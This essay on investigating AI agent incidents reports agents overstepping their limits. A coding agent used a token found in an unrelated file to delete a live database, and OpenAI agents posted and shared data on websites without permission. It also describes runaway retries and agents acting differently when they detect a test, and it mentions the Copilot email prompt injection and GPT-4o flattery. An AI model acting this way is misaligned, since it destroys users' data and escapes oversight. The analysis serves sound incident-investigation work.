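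An agent may also behave differently if it detects a test. Language models can sometimes recognise a test from clues such as invented customer names or a date that doesn't match the files. If the agent is more careful when it suspects a test, the replays will understate how often it deletes live data. The error message could also look like a trap. Removing it would then make the agent less suspicious, and the comparison would mix the effect of that change with the message's direct effect. Investigators can make the copy more realistic and search the agent's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but an agent can notice a test without mentioning it.

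The agent's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted. The log may contain the sentence "This is an expired copy, so I can delete it", which suggests that the error message was decisive. But a language model can give a plausible reason that had little influence on its choice. If the agent still deleted the data in 30% of replays without the error message, the stated reason would be a poor explanation.

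Investigators can also edit the reasoning itself, but the position of the changed text can affect how the model responds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that moved false claims, word for word, from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often after the move. To test the sentence about the expired copy, investigators should therefore remove or replace it where it stands rather than move it to another part of the log.

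## Case reports of AI agent incidents

To replay a run, investigators need the log, the model and a copy of the environment. After a real incident, usually only the companies involved have these. Everyone else depends on case reports, such as a founder's post, a vendor's blog or a security firm's summary. A report's value as evidence depends on who wrote it and when. Two incidents from 2026 left very different records.

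### The deleted volume at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was the AI code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the day after the deletion, that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, when it found a credential that did not match.

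The agent decided, without being asked, to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a way to do this and found an API token (a password that programs use) in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Several background conditions made the command more damaging. Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and had not known that it could also delete volumes. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. It also kept each volume's backups with the volume, and according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS's newest remaining backup was three months old. When customers arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental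 firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

A little over 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote in his post that three months of bookings were gone. At that point, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered it. The harm was therefore a disruption rather than a permanent loss, and anyone who relied on Crane's post would have greatly overstated it.

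The two companies also disagree about the conditions. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token to one operation, environment or resource. Railway replies that a token with the right scope was available, but its website did not make clear which one to choose, so Crane's token had the widest access possible. An investigator could settle this by checking which options the website offered when Crane created the token.

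The dispute about the backups matters more for the size of the loss. Railway explains on its blog that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that it keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site. If so, the data existed throughout, and part of the disruption happened because it took more than a day to confirm this.

### What would have saved the data

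The published accounts are good enough to apply the but-for test to several conditions.

| One thing changed | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the mismatch and stops | No deletion |
| The token works only for web domains | Railway refuses the command, unless the agent finds another token |
| The API allows 48 hours to undo a deletion | Staff restore the volume the same afternoon |
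| PocketOS has a current backup elsewhere | Staff restore most of the data from it |
| Railway identifies its disaster backup at once | A shorter disruption |

The evidence that a 48-hour window would have helped PocketOS is unusually strong. Railway already offered that window to customers who deleted a volume through its website, and extended it to the API after the incident. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so PocketOS would have had plenty of time to use it.

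Each change in the table would have prevented or reduced the harm, so each missing safeguard is a but-for cause of at least part of it. Crane calls the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure. These descriptions can all be true, and the agent's decision was still necessary for the harm. If the agent had stopped and asked instead, none of the disruption would have happened. The decision is also clearly linked to the harm because deleting storage without checking what it holds makes data loss more likely.

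The danger existed without this agent, however. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer reports losing a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway's chief executive seems to have been unaware of this, since he told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

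PocketOS was also lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because Railway keeps a snapshot in case someone deletes a whole volume, which happens in Railway's own infrastructure. An agent that had emptied the database's tables but left the volume in place might therefore have done more lasting harm, even with a less drastic command.

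### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane and many news stories presented this reply as a confession.

The agent wrote the reply after the deletion and at Crane's request, so the reply is even weaker evidence of why the agent acted than its reasoning at the time would be. The claim about guessing may be right, but Crane's post contains none of the agent's reasoning from before the deletion to support it.

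The reply quotes a rule against destructive or irreversible "git commands" that the user has not requested. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. The deletion was a command to a cloud host, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. PocketOS might therefore conclude that the rule was too narrow, not that the agent ignored it. Investigators could test this by replaying the run with a rule that mentions cloud storage.

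Crane's post includes the delete command and the agent's later explanation, but not the session log. It leaves unclear what instructions the agent had received that afternoon, what the agent could see about the volume, and whether someone had set Cursor to run commands without approval. It also gives no total cost. A single run cannot show how often Opus 4.6 would delete the volume in such situations.

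Public collections of incidents do not fill these gaps. The AI Incident Database entry on PocketOS reproduces a press report that retells Crane's story and dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday. This small mistake matters because an investigator who searched Railway's records for the wrong day would not find the deletion.

### The accounting agent's $50,000 bill

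The second incident comes from *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report by Google's security consultants on what they and Google's threat researchers have seen in the field. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) brought it to wider attention, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it in detail.

A global financial services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent could read and change the company's billing databases directly. It found a corrupted null value, a damaged entry where the ledger should have recorded that there was no data. It called a formatting tool to deal with the entry, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the entry rather than stopping or asking for help. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up a bill of about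 $50,000 and disrupted live transactions, all without an attacker's involvement.

The bill is easier to attribute than the harm at PocketOS, for the same reason that Knight Capital's unwanted trades were easy to identify. Cloud providers charge for each call, so the company could list the calls and their prices. The calls cost at most $3.33 each on average. If they all cost the same and were spread evenly over an hour, the bill under other baselines would have been roughly as follows.

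| Baseline | Bill | Difference from $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops when the tool fails | Almost nothing | About $50,000 |
| A cap stops the agent after 200 calls | $670 | $49,300 |
| Staff stop the agent after ten minutes | $8,300 | $41,700 |

Churchill blames the missing cap. He says the agent "did exactly what it was built to do" and that nobody had told it when to give up. The table shows that a cap would have avoided nearly the whole bill, but so would a change in the agent's behavior, so the missing cap does not clear the agent. The two effects add up to almost twice the loss, as they did for the deleted database and its missing backups.

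The corrupted entry was also a but-for cause, but it is a poor excuse for the vendor because the company used the agent to deal with such anomalies in the ledger. The failure of the formatting tool is a somewhat better excuse, although any agent that relies on tools will sometimes have one fail.

The disrupted transactions are a separate harm and may have had a different cause. Churchill connects them with the agent's permission to change live data. If he is right, removing that permission would have protected the transactions without reducing the bill. But thousands of rapid requests can also slow a database down without changing anything in it. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the database's records of what the agent changed and how long other requests waited.

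More than 15,000 calls in an hour is over four a second, which is very fast for one chain of expensive requests to a language model. Either many calls ran at the same time or some went to another kind of paid service. If many ran at the same time, the code that let the agent start them together may be partly at fault.

Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the company is anonymous and has given no account of its own. In the PocketOS incident, by contrast, two named companies contradict each other in public. Their disagreement gave each a reason to publish facts that the other had left out, so this incident is better documented.

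How quickly a company notices a runaway agent depends partly on which records it watches. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service logs a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. A spending alarm would have come far too late to stop an agent that spent $50,000 within the hour, but an alarm on the number of calls could have stopped it early.

### Counting what OpenAI's agents did

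In both incidents, the harm was in one place. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of the models' cyber abilities. OpenAI then had to find out what else its agents had done. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that OpenAI told Reuters in September that its review of agent activity had so far found nothing else of the same "severity or scale".

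Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that outside researchers had meanwhile found traces of agents on at least a dozen more websites. The agents, which seemed to come from OpenAI, had posted messages and shared data without permission. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's statement, which does not rule out smaller incidents.

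A developer's logs can cover everything its agents sent, but they do not show what happened on the receiving websites or how much work it took to fix. A website's records show what arrived, but not always who sent it, which is why the researchers could say only that the agents seemed to be OpenAI's. Matching the two would be much more convincing than using either alone. If a message on a website also appears in OpenAI's logs, the company's agent sent it. If it does not, either the logs are incomplete or the agent belonged to someone else. The number of sites also does not measure harm, since a stray message on an old wiki may take its volunteers only a minute to delete.

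### Categories of cause and the records to test them

Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for collecting such evidence consistently. They modelled it on methods from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error.

The framework divides causes into system factors, contextual factors and the agent's own errors. System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools and users). Ezell and colleagues call the errors "cognitive", but mean only visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do.

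The categories can overlap. For example, a badly chosen training reward is part of the system, but it also expresses a task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best suggests a remedy. That is sensible for preventing the next incident, but it means the number of causes in a category doesn't measure how much that category contributed.

Even a developer with all the records can struggle to identify the cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI suspected several changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone but may have caused the flattery together. Testing the changes one at a time would have missed such a combined effect.

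To test possible causes, Ezell and colleagues want activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about its tools. They distinguish what every incident report should contain from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Record | In every report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times |
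| System | Exact model and version, settings such as temperature and random seed | Training details and a log of every change |
| Tools | Version, powers, access requirements | Each attempted action, the tool's response, and its state before, during and after |

For serious incidents, they also want investigators to have secure access to the same model version, which replay requires.

An example from Ezell and colleagues shows why the private records matter. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These failures would need different remedies, even though both would cause the same leak.

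These records may not last long. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. A company that suffers a loss should ask its vendors to preserve the logs immediately, because they may be deleted before it files a lawsuit six months later. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents in riskier roles, such as those that can make purchases or help with financial decisions.

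### The framework applied to PocketOS

PocketOS is a good test because Crane published more than most victims do. For each possible cause, the framework identifies a record that would help confirm it.

| Type of factor | Possible cause | Record needed | In Crane's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The rule covered git commands but not cloud storage | Full text of the rules | One rule and a few phrases |
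| Scaffolding | Cursor did not hold the command for approval | Cursor's settings and component logs | No |
| Tools | The token allowed deletion, and the API had no undo | Token settings, API documentation | Crane's description |
| Information | The agent could not see that the volume was live | What Railway's system returned to the agent | No |
| Understanding | The agent took the live volume for a staging one | Reasoning written before the command | Only the later explanation |
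| Decision-making | The agent deleted instead of asking | Log of actions | The command itself |

The framework works well as a list of questions, directing attention to Cursor's approval settings, which Crane's post discusses only in terms of the company's marketing, and to what the agent could see before it acted. If Railway's system had labelled the volume as live, the agent overlooked or disregarded the label. If there was no label, a careful human might also have misunderstood what the volume was, but probably would not have deleted it.

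The framework is less helpful for explaining how the deletion turned into a loss. Its categories explain why an agent acts, but the backups, the missing undo and the slow recovery determined how much harm followed and had no influence on the agent's choice. An analyst could file them under "tools", but that would group conditions that led to the decision with conditions that only increased the harm. Investigators who use the framework should keep the two separate, as *Dura* separates buying at an inflated price from losing money later.

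Ezell and colleagues ask companies to record how an agent gained access to a tool, and give examples such as credentials from the user or the developer. A smaller gap is that their examples don't include a token the agent found in an unrelated file. Any such list should include this case, because an agent can do whatever the passwords and tokens it can read allow.

The framework also has no baseline. Investigators can use it to establish that the token, the rule and the agent's misunderstanding all contributed, but not what would have happened without any one of them. To determine that, they would still have to reason through each change, as in the earlier table, or replay the run.

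### What European and American authorities ask

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to the national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

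The test is broad because it includes harm that a system causes indirectly. If software misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it gives the wrong treatment, the harm still counts, even though the doctor chose the treatment. The provider must report the incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for the most widespread breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure.

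A reasonable likelihood is a much lower standard than courts apply when they award damages, because the reporting deadlines are short and few investigators could separate an agent's decision from its background in 15 days. The provider may send an incomplete report first and must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule protects the evidence needed for replay, since an engineer who fixes the agent on the first day may destroy the only version investigators could use to learn why it failed.

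The Act also requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, compared with the 30 days that Ezell and colleagues found at Anthropic. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice for such models, under which developers would report "the chain of events that (directly or indirectly) led to the serious incident" and include a root cause analysis. They object that the EU had not explained how to carry out this analysis or what information to base it on.

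The PocketOS incident would probably not have triggered either duty, because writing software is not one of the Act's high-risk uses and a temporary loss of business records is hard to describe as serious harm to property. A report would not settle liability anyway. The EU has separate rules for that, including presumptions of causation for defective products.

The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. This position concerns who is accountable for an agent's conduct, and it is compatible with any finding about how much of a loss the agent's decision caused.

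### How people assign cause and blame

People have to interpret these records, and their judgements of cause depend on more than the facts, as Carro and Lagnado found using stories about hacked bank accounts. In their first experiment, 50 participants judged a case in which the user asked only for money and the AI chose to get it by hacking. Participants rated the AI as more causal than the user. They also thought it was better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38 on a 100-point scale). Of their explanations, 26% referred to intention or foresight and 20% to autonomy.

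The next experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself, with between 52 and 56 people in each group. Participants gave the AI nearly the same average causal rating when the user chose the goal and the AI chose the method (80) as when the AI also chose the goal, in order to gain power (78).

Participants also rated the user as less causal when the story included the AI's developer, even though the user's actions were the same. They judged the developer highly causal, and their ratings of the AI did not drop. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so a high rating for the developer did not require a lower one for the user. A review panel may therefore judge the user more harshly if it has not yet heard about the developer, which is a reason to list every party before asking anyone for an opinion.

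In another version, the story divided the AI system into a language model and an agentic tool that acted on its output. Participants judged the tool to be more causal. Crane similarly treats the incident as a failure of Cursor and Railway, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. Crane may be right, but an investigator should test whether another model in the same tool would have deleted the volume before drawing that conclusion.

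Investigators cannot correct these judgements by assuming that a panel is always too hard or always too lenient on AI. In the studies that Carro and Lagnado review, people tended to blame automated vehicles more than human drivers, judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision in farming.

Carro and Lagnado found that people judged a human more causal than an AI for the same action. A panel could check for this effect by reading two versions of the PocketOS events, one in which an agent finds the token and deletes the volume, and another in which a contractor does. If the members' answers about whether the data would have survived without the delete command differ between the two versions, something other than the evidence has influenced them.
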